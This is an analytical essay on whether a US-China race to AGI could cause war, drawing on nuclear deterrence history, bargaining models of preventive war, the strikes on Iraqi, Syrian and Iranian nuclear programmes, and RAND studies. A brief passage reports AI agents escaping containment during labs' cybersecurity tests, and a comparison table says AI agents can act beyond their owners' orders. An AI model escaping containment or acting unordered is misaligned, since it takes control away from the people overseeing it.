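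The Cold War peace can't settle whether competition provokes war or deters it. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent a year, the superpowers would have had a 96 per cent chance of avoiding one for 40 years. At 1 per cent a year, that chance would have been 67 per cent, and at 2 per cent, 45 per cent. Forty years of peace are therefore compatible with a risk most people would consider intolerable. Green adds that other features of the period, such as having only two great powers, might also explain the peace.

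The two sides are partly compatible. Fear of retaliation probably made leaders cautious. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz says of the Cuban crisis that "Nuclear weapons induce caution all around". But Kennedy's caution could not have stopped the captain of the B-59, and a secure arsenal does not prevent a false alarm. The better supported conclusion is that the ability to strike back removed most of the reasons for a deliberate attack but left a risk of war by mistake.

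### What each reading predicts for a new race

If Jervis and Waltz are right, a race is dangerous until both sides can retaliate. The United States and China already can, so by their argument a race to AGI would begin after the dangerous period. Coming second would harm the loser but not threaten its survival, unless AGI took away its ability to retaliate.

The work of Green, Lieber and Press is less reassuring. It suggests that neither country would stop once it had enough, and that governments would want AGI because it might break the stalemate. Consistent with this, Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Even if AGI never gave either side a real advantage, each might spend years pursuing one and fearing that the other had found it.

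If Sagan is right, a race should cause more accidents, because organisations in a hurry make more mistakes. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives an example from an ordinary weapons programme. The US military planned 103 tests of a dangerous kind of airflow around its V-22 aircraft but carried out only 33 because of pressure to keep to the schedule. In April 2000 this airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. No rival was about to field a better V-22, so a real race could create even more pressure to cut testing. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has since argued, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

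### Nuclear weapons and AGI compared

All these predictions assume that AGI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that matter. The resemblance is uneven.

| | Nuclear weapons | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Can rivals see and count it?** | Mostly. Satellites can find silos and bases, though not submarines at sea. | Only in part. Satellites can find data centres but can't show what the AI can do. |
| **Does having it deter attack?** | Yes, if enough weapons would survive. | Unknown. It would depend on the weapons or cyberattacks that AGI made possible. |
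| **Is there a second strike?** | Yes, mainly from submarines and protected or mobile missiles. | None that is obvious. A copy of the model is little use without chips to run it. |
| **Does a lead last?** | The American monopoly lasted four years, and later leads in numbers mattered less. | Disputed. Rivals might catch up in months, or the leader might pull away for good. |
| **Does it have civilian uses?** | Reactors do, but the weapons have almost none. | Most uses are civilian, and the same model can do military work. |
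| **Who builds it?** | Governments and their contractors. | Mostly private companies. |
| **Can it escape its owner's control?** | It can't act by itself, though it can go off by accident. | Possibly, because an AI agent can take actions that nobody ordered. |

Difficulty in counting matters most early in a race. The missile gap ended because launchers could be counted, being large, fixed in place and built for one purpose. AI has no comparable unit to count. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that AI can be measured in so many ways, from research spending to business use, that carefully chosen measures can support almost any story about who is ahead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, add that inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other forces, but to check an AI model properly they might need to see code and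 data that reveal both military and commercial secrets.

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for competition in AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Wallace defines an arms race as requiring military spending to grow unusually fast, by more than about 10 per cent a year. The Pentagon spent roughly $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent. Most AI spending is private, and he argues that including it would only weaken the case for calling this an arms race.

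That argument fits AI as it was in 2021 better than it fits AGI. If a commercial model could design weapons and break into military networks, companies' spending on it would affect the balance of power whatever they intended. Scharre accepts that AI could bring great power. As Europe industrialised, its share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. But that took more than a century, which is very different from a lead that wins a war within a year or two.

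### Would the winner take everything?

A January 2026 essay from Australia's Lowy Institute argues that AGI would remove the conditions that kept the Cold War stable. If the first country to get AGI wins permanently, rivals have reason to race rather than settle into a stalemate. Two rival governments might both know that the technology was unsafe and still rush to use it, because a disaster would hit everyone while only the winner would get the prize. The essay calls this the "suicide region", which Tan models mathematically in *The Suicide Region*. Investors normally delay a very uncertain project so they can learn more before committing money. In Tan's model, waiting is dangerous because a rival may move first, but a failed project can also destroy far more than the money invested in it.

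The Lowy essay warns of "preemption", by which it means launching an unfinished AGI before the rival does, rather than attacking the rival. The nuclear race did not have this danger in the same form. A country that built a faulty bomb mostly endangered itself and its neighbours, and a country that waited could still build a good one later.

The argument depends on the winner's lead being permanent, but Paul Bracken doubts that technological leads last. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he argues that rivals soon copy an advance or find something better, so the ability to change direction quickly may matter more than being first. Vaynman and Volpe also expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time. The small gap between American and Chinese models supports these views so far, but it can't rule out an intelligence explosion, which would create a new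 kind of lead. The Lowy essay also assumes that losing would be about as bad as extinction, which is doubtful for a country with nuclear weapons.

Bracken remains worried because he expects AI to spread into nuclear forces and help countries track the mobile missiles and submarines that are supposed to survive an attack. If he is right, it is misleading to compare AGI with nuclear weapons as though they were separate, since AGI could change how safe nuclear weapons are.

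### Who decides, and what if it gets out?

The government that ran the Manhattan Project could decide when to build the bomb, where to keep it and whether to use it. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that AI's main developers, ideas and money are in the private sector, so it is too late for governments to monopolise AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions. But when a company releases a model to the public, the harm may come later from users the company doesn't know, whereas no government has ever offered nuclear weapons to the public.

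Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power. The comparison is less useful for understanding deterrence, which works best when each side knows whom to threaten. If a stranger used an American company's model to attack China, Beijing might not know whether to blame the user, the company or Washington.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when an AI system might escape its developer's control. Ben Hayum writes in a report for CNAS that in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. None of these agents was AGI, and breaking out of a test is far from seizing power, but nuclear missiles don't act on their own to complete a task. Fear of losing control of AI gives both governments a reason to cooperate that the Cold War superpowers lacked, though it could also give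 one government a reason to attack the other's project.

### The case for keeping the comparison

Some defenders of the comparison accept most of these differences but argue that the nuclear age is still the best guide available. Chakravorti (2026) prefers it to the usual parallels with electricity and the Industrial Revolution because AI, like nuclear weapons, endangers whole societies and requires coordination between states. He also sees similarities to the brinkmanship and weak institutions of the early nuclear years. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) draws on the same period and expresses a wish for a new Henry Kissinger to do for AI what he did for nuclear strategy in the 1950s.

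One practical response to the problem of counting is to track chips. Software is easy to hide, but the most advanced chips are scarce physical objects that only a few companies can make. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes treating them "more like uranium", with tighter export controls and monitoring. This would show roughly how much computing power a rival had, but not how well the rival used it. DeepSeek's success with weakened chips suggests that skillful use can make a large difference.

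*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, raises a different objection. It argues that comparing AI with all-out nuclear war revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. It suggests nuclear winter as a better model, in which disruptions spread through many systems in ways that are hard to predict. That model fits disinformation and economic upheaval better than it fits a race between two governments, where the main concern is one side's fear of the other.

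The years before 1962 match that kind of fear more closely than the settled stalemate people usually have in mind. Americans then could not count Soviet missiles, Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength, and both sides had forces that a surprise attack might destroy. But in one respect, the country that is behind today starts from a stronger position. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb and relied on its army to deter the United States, whereas China already has nuclear missiles that can reach American cities.

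## When does a coming shift in power lead to an attack?

A state is most tempted to attack when it expects a rival to grow much stronger soon, thinks an attack would work and does not fear the response. After 1945 the United States knew that its nuclear monopoly would not last, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants. Such attacks have delayed nuclear programmes by between a few months and many years. No country has launched one in peacetime against a rival that already had nuclear weapons.

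### A deal nobody can promise to keep

War wastes lives and money, so two rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they disagree over territory worth $100 billion, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them $10 billion. Fighting is then worth $40 billion to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why sensible leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a split.

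"Rationalist Explanations for War" (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states fail to reach a bargain that would avoid war. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. The other is a commitment problem: one side will later be strong enough to break the bargain, and it cannot credibly promise to keep it because no court or police force can hold a state to its word.

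Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. One country is declining. Its chance of winning a war is 0.7 now but would be only 0.1 in the second period. A war reduces each side's total by 0.1. If the declining country attacks now, it can expect 0.7 of both periods minus 0.1, or 1.3, and the rising country can expect 0.5.

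Both states would do better than in a war if the declining state received 0.7 in each period, for a total of 1.4, and its rival received the remaining 0.6. But the rising state would have no reason to keep this bargain in the second period. The declining state's only alternative would then be a war worth 0.1 minus 0.1, or nothing, so its rival could offer it nothing. The most the rising state can credibly offer is everything in the first period and nothing in the second. The declining state attacks because this peace is worth only 1 to it, less than the 1.3 it expects from attacking now.

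If the declining state's later chance of winning were 0.5, it could expect 0.4 from a war in the second period, so its rival would have to offer it at least that much. Peace could then be worth 1.4 to the declining state, and it would not attack.

Powell's general rule in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the first version of the example, they would save 0.2. The rising state could secure 0.5 by fighting now and 0.8 by waiting to fight in the second period. This gain of 0.3 is larger than the saving, so the rule also predicts war. If the same shift takes many periods, the change in each may be small enough for the rising state to appease its rival with concessions in each period. Patell and Guest cite this logic when they warn that an American lead in AI might provoke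 an attack.

Fearon argues that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. But the fear did make them more willing to risk war.

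A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. If the rising state in the example could hold the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.5, it could give that state a total of 1.3 and keep 0.7 for itself, more than the 0.5 it would get from war. In earlier centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, for much the same reason.

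A pre-emptive attack can come from the same problem. Suppose each of two equal states would have a 0.7 chance of winning if it struck first and a 0.3 chance if it struck second, and war would cost each of them 0.15 of the value of the prize. Each would need at least 0.55 of the prize to prefer peace to striking first, so no peaceful split could satisfy both. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 0.6, each would need 0.45, and they could share the prize peacefully. Powell points out that a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out every peaceful split, and that smaller advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

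### Attacking on suspicion

So far we have assumed that both states know exactly how power will shift. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, introduces work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on what happens when they don't. Most large, sudden shifts come from a government's decision, such as building nuclear weapons. If a rival could see that decision and would respond by attacking, the government would do better not to take it, and there would be neither a shift nor a war. War becomes a danger when a government thinks it can hide its programme until the weapons are ready, because its rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence.

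Suppose the declining state in the earlier example only suspects that its rival has a weapons programme. If there is no programme, the declining state will still have a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the second period, which is worth 0.6 after the cost of war. It then does better to attack whenever it thinks the programme is more than 50 per cent likely to exist. If it attacks at 60 per cent and its estimate is sound, four in ten such attacks will hit a country that has no weapons programme.

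Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective a preventive attack would be, the more likely it is to hit a country that has no weapons programme. If the attacker in the example had an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, it would attack once it thought there was about a 29 per cent chance that the programme existed. This may help explain why a very strong state would attack a weak one on poor evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

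A government must also guess how far a programme has got. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a state that receives imperfect intelligence about a rival's progress towards a bomb. The state waits while the bomb seems far off, because the programme might fail or the rival might agree to stop, and attacks when it thinks the bomb is close. Because its intelligence can be wrong, it may attack a programme that was making no progress, or wait too long and find that its rival already has the bomb.

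Better information would prevent some of these wars, but it could also cause others. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

### Attacks that governments rejected

Nuclear programmes are a good test of these theories because a bomb can change the balance of power quickly. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons. Governments have also seriously considered many other attacks that they never carried out.

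The first long debate about preventive war concerned the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued soon after World War II that a ruthless United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic bombs. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to bring about peace. President Truman's government disowned the idea, and the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks. President Eisenhower considered preventive war again after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, but by the end of 1954 his government's official policy rejected it.

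The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets got the bomb, though bargaining theory might seem to predict an attack because the shift in power was large and Washington expected it. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and the Red Army still threatened Western Europe. American officials also overestimated how much time they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be wrong, and the bargaining model leaves out such moral objections.

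The United States faced the same question about China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and Fuhrmann reports that the options included sending in Taiwanese saboteurs and attacking Chinese facilities with small nuclear weapons. The United States decided against an attack, partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Some American analysts had also argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power, in which case there was little shift for an attack to prevent.

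Other governments came close to attacking. In the 1980s, Indian leaders planned to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi approved a strike before calling it off at the last minute. India held back partly because it feared international condemnation. In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said the government had been prepared to risk a war. Negotiators instead reached a deal that froze the programme for several years.

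### Iraq and Syria

Israel's two raids were much closer to the theory's simplest case, in which an attacker can stop the shift in power with one strike and little harm to itself. Iraq and Syria each depended on a single main facility, neither was about to build a bomb, and neither was in a good position to retaliate.

France had supplied Iraq's Osiraq reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it, but Israel believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make nuclear weapons. Iranian aircraft had bombed the reactor in September 1980 but caused only minor damage. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust.

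Experts still disagree about how long Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear program. The raid removed one route to a bomb, but Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War, it missed some because it didn't know they existed or where they were. Israel's raid may therefore have slowed Iraq's progress toward a bomb while making its leaders more determined to get one and better at hiding their work.

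The attack on Syria had a clearer result. In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because an attack without warning "would create severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, so the delay has lasted almost 20 years, although the civil war that began in 2011 must account for some of it.

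Both raids came years before the targeted country could have built a bomb. An early strike has fewer targets to hit, and they are usually easier to reach, but it is harder to justify because the threat is still distant.

### Iran

Iran was a much harder target. It had several important facilities, some deep underground, and thousands of people with the skills to rebuild. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. According to Just Security, the head of US intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but Trump dismissed her assessment. The attackers were therefore trying to remove Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly, without proof that it had decided to build one.

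American and Israeli officials disagreed about how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency at first put the delay at "maybe a few months", while Gabbard said Iran would need years to rebuild its plants. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission thought the strikes had set back Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons by "many years". Some of these estimates measure different things. Iran might need years to restore the bombed plants but much less time to make one bomb at a hidden site from uranium it had already enriched.

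Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a single bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, they estimated nine months to a year, about six months longer, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, which may have delayed Iran more than the estimate suggests. David Albright, a former UN inspector, said that bombs can't destroy knowledge but that practical skill "certainly can be destroyed".

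The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that American leaders gave both a preventive reason, to set back Iran's nuclear programme, and a pre-emptive one, to forestall an Iranian missile attack. This time Iran did much more damage in response, by choking off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. Fuhrmann had listed this among the risks of an attack years earlier.

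After two months, including a truce that began on 7 April, the American estimate of nine months to a year had not changed. US forces had concentrated on conventional targets, and much of what remained of the nuclear programme was probably too deep to bomb. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Most of it is in easily moved cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

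The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. A government deciding whether to attack again would have to rely more on suspicion than it did in 2025.

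The United States and Iran resumed negotiations in June 2026. Their memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (Hussain, 2026) describes this as a return to the old exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief. The commitment problem now affects both sides, because Iran could restart its programme and the United States, which left an earlier nuclear deal in 2018, could reimpose sanctions once Iran has given up its uranium.

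Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that accounts of the commitment problem explain why a war starts but not how fighting makes peace possible again. In the two-period example, the problem disappears because the winner takes everything. Iran's case supports their objection, because two campaigns destroyed a great deal but left the country with uranium, scientists and a stronger reason to want a bomb. Its rivals may soon have to decide again whether to attack.

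### When do threatened states strike?

Individual cases could be misleading, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. Fear that the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively was the main factor that made states more likely to consider or carry out an attack. The 2010 version of the study identifies three sources of that fear: earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target, and conflicting foreign policy interests.

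Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This is surprising, because these risks clearly influenced American decisions about China and North Korea and India's decision about Pakistan. The most likely explanation is that Fuhrmann and Kreps counted plans as well as attacks. A government may seriously consider a strike because it feels threatened, then decide against it because of the risks. They also studied only targets without nuclear weapons, so their results can't show whether fear of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack.

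Judging by the theory and the cases, five variables affect whether a declining state attacks: the size, speed and visibility of the shift, the chance that an attack will succeed, and the damage from retaliation. In the original example, the state attacks because fighting is worth 1.3 to it and peace only 1. Changing any one of the five variables can be enough to prevent the attack.

| Variable | Change to the example | Value of attacking now | Value of the best peace |
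|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the shift** | Its later chance of winning is 0.5, not 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| **Speed of the shift** | The shift comes three-quarters of the way through, not halfway | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| **Visibility** | It thinks there is only a 40% chance that the programme exists | 1.3 | 1.36 |
| **Chance of success** | Its chance of winning now is 0.5, not 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Cost of retaliation** | War costs it 0.5, not 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

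How the speed of a shift in power affects the risk of attack depends on what the attacker can do in the time available. A fast shift gives the rising state little time to offer compensation, but it also gives the attacker little time to notice the danger and prepare. The Soviet Union built its bomb sooner than most American officials expected, and by then the United States had missed the easiest time to prevent it.

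An open programme can make an attack less likely, because it lets a country prove that it is not building weapons and makes a secret dash for them harder. It can also make an attack more likely by confirming a rival's fears and showing it what to bomb. Iraq's Osiraq reactor was under international inspection and was still the easiest part of the country's nuclear programme to destroy. The secret sites that followed were harder for an attacker to find, but the secrecy also gave Iraq's neighbours less reason to trust the programme.

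An attack's chance of success depends on the attacker's strength and the number of targets. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could not have destroyed the programme alone. Even the United States and Israel could not be sure of stopping Iran, because its programme did not depend on any single site. An attack that only delays a programme by a few months may still be worthwhile if it allows time for a deal, but it can also convince the target to work faster and in secret.

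Nuclear weapons make retaliation more destructive than anything else could. Only one of the attacks Fuhrmann lists targeted a country that already had nuclear weapons. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear site in 1991, but it was already at war and the missiles landed far from the target.

In 1969, during fighting on its border with China, the Soviet Union came closer to a preventive strike of this kind than any other government is known to have come. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier but had few ways to deliver one. Soviet leaders seriously considered bombing China's nuclear facilities, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react. The Soviet Union did not attack, and it began border talks with China that October. China's arsenal, though small and vulnerable, may have made Soviet leaders hesitate, but American disapproval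 and China's willingness to talk could also explain their restraint.

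## How could the race to AGI lead to war?

If the United States or China attacked its rival's AGI project, the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. RAND researchers who studied the possibility of such an attack in 2025 thought it unlikely. But the risk depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI, and leaders now take it more seriously. The race could also lead to war if governments misjudged each other's strength, if automated systems left them less time to make decisions in a crisis, or if competition over chips worsened the dispute over Taiwan.

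### An attack by the country that is behind

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that motivate racing also give rivals a reason to attack. If the United States were about to win, they suggest, China might reason that letting the American project finish would leave it permanently insecure, and that a full nuclear war would be about as bad. But a limited attack on data centres and chip factories might not lead to nuclear war, because the United States would want to avoid one too. The attack would only have to remove the American lead, not end the project.

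China could attack with missiles, a cyber operation or even small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, since they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. China's official promise not to use nuclear weapons first would not rule out a cyberattack on a data centre. Karl Mueller's essay for Kreps and colleagues adds power stations, AI researchers and the models themselves to the possible targets, and sabotage and assassination to the possible methods. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these methods against weapons programmes.

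Better American security could make an attack more tempting. If Chinese spies can steal American models, China can keep up without attacking, but the United States gains little by racing. An attack may become China's only way to avoid losing if American security stops the spies. Moving the work into a few heavily guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack. By this reasoning, the small gap between American and Chinese models helps keep the peace, even if theft and copying explain part of the gap.

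It is less clear whether slow progress would be safer than fast progress. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if it arrived suddenly, because rivals could see a gradual lead coming and interfere with it. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, is more hopeful. He draws on RAND's research in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, to suggest that if AI spreads slowly, countries that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. Slow progress gives a government more chances to attack but usually less need to, unless it can see its country falling further behind every year.

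Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country over work that looks harmless. Even so, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The risk would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But the Cuban crisis is a mixed precedent, because Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike.

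Mueller suggests that China might prefer to follow closely behind the American project rather than stop it, letting American companies pay for the discoveries and then putting them to better use. In that case China would want to spy on American laboratories, but attacking them would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

### An attack by the leader

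The country leading the race to AGI may be more likely to launch a preventive attack than the country that is behind, though most discussion concerns the latter. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for such a war. They judged war unlikely, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

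A country with AGI might be more likely to attack a rival than a country without it. One likely reason is that it would have seen what AGI can do instead of relying on forecasts. It might also have new cyber weapons, and would know roughly what the rival still had to do to catch up. The United States was in a similar position from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, but it had few bombs then and thought the Soviets would take longer to build their own.

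A leader might also want more than delay. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan for an American victory requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack. It would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. They call this "a tall order". A government that tried it and met resistance would have to back down or fight.

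Some people already argue that the country leading the race should be ready to attack its rival. Jacob Stokes, for example, proposes that the United States, which is ahead, prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. If Beijing takes such proposals seriously, it has a further reason to strike first, since waiting would mean facing an American attack as well as an American AGI.

### Misjudging who is stronger

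Two governments can also fight because each expects to win. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes this more likely because nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about the balance of power.

In the earlier example, two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion, and each would lose $10 billion by fighting. If each thinks its AI gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain $60 billion from a war, and no division of the territory can satisfy both. Peaceful agreement becomes impossible here once the two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent. At least one side must be wrong about its chances, though the mistake could be a reasonable one.

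Secret cyberattacks could produce this kind of double confidence. One country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had broken into its military networks. Both would be confident, the intruder because of its access and the victim because it had not noticed the break-in. If the intruder revealed the break-in to correct the victim's mistake, the victim would repair its networks and the intruder would lose its advantage.

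In his essay for the RAND collection, Fearon expects hacking to have the opposite effect. A general who cannot tell whether an enemy is inside the army's computers should be less confident in any complicated operation. He thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides feel the same way. He makes an exception for a country whose AI could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the enemy's, since an attack might then look easier for a while. Uncertainty will therefore make leaders cautious if they worry about hidden faults in their own country's forces, but it may not if they assume the enemy's AI is overrated.

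### Less time to decide

A race would speed up the development of military AI, and faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments might eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Automation might appeal most to weaker states that fear losing their weapons in a first strike.

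In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* confidently predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. But a president with sole control of the arsenal could still act on a false warning from an AI system. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communication, and that a huge number of ordinary military networks feed or could feed into them. It predicts that AI will spread through conventional weapons and intelligence networks over the next decade, which could bring AI into the information a president relies on.

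AI might sometimes make better decisions than frightened people. But its abilities improve unevenly, so a system that is excellent at tracking missiles may be poor at understanding an enemy's motives. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI built to treat leaders as perfectly rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy could also deceive such a system.

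Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because somebody always has to decide to fight. But an accident during a crisis can change what leaders decide, and automation could leave no time for someone like Stanislav Petrov to judge that a warning is false. The roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the risks may change as people learn more about AI systems. A race would give armed forces less time to learn about these systems before relying on them.

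### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. American AI companies depend on factories within easy reach of Chinese missiles, so the United States has one more reason to defend Taiwan. Export controls already deny China many of the best chips those factories make, so China would lose less than the United States if production stopped. If Chinese leaders thought that Taiwanese chips were about to enable the United States to build AGI, a blockade might look like a way to slow the Americans down.

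Dependence on Taiwan's chips also discourages war to some extent. Chip factories are fragile, so China could not count on capturing them in working order. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a blockade would come too late if AGI were only months away. Any war over Taiwan would also badly damage China's economy.

AGI could also change how a war is fought. American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon thinks that if China had AGI first, better targeting could help it disable them early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States could respond by relying more on submarines and mobile launchers. If both sides had AGI, he guesses that the defender would benefit more, because an attacker has to expose itself by crossing open ground to take territory. To invade Taiwan, China would have to cross at least 130 kilometres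 of sea.

Of the ways the race could lead to war, a conflict over Taiwan requires the fewest assumptions. The United States and China could fight over the island even if nobody believed in superintelligence, since the dispute is decades old. Nuclear weapons also protect Taiwan less reliably than they protect either country's own territory, because an attacker might doubt that Washington would risk an American city for it. Mueller warns that once a war had begun, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions, even if AI played no part in starting the war.

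### Why RAND's researchers expected peace

Burdette and Demelash based their low estimate on four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The last variable matters because a powerful country is only dangerous if it will use its power. The United States, for example, has not attacked Britain or France over their nuclear weapons.

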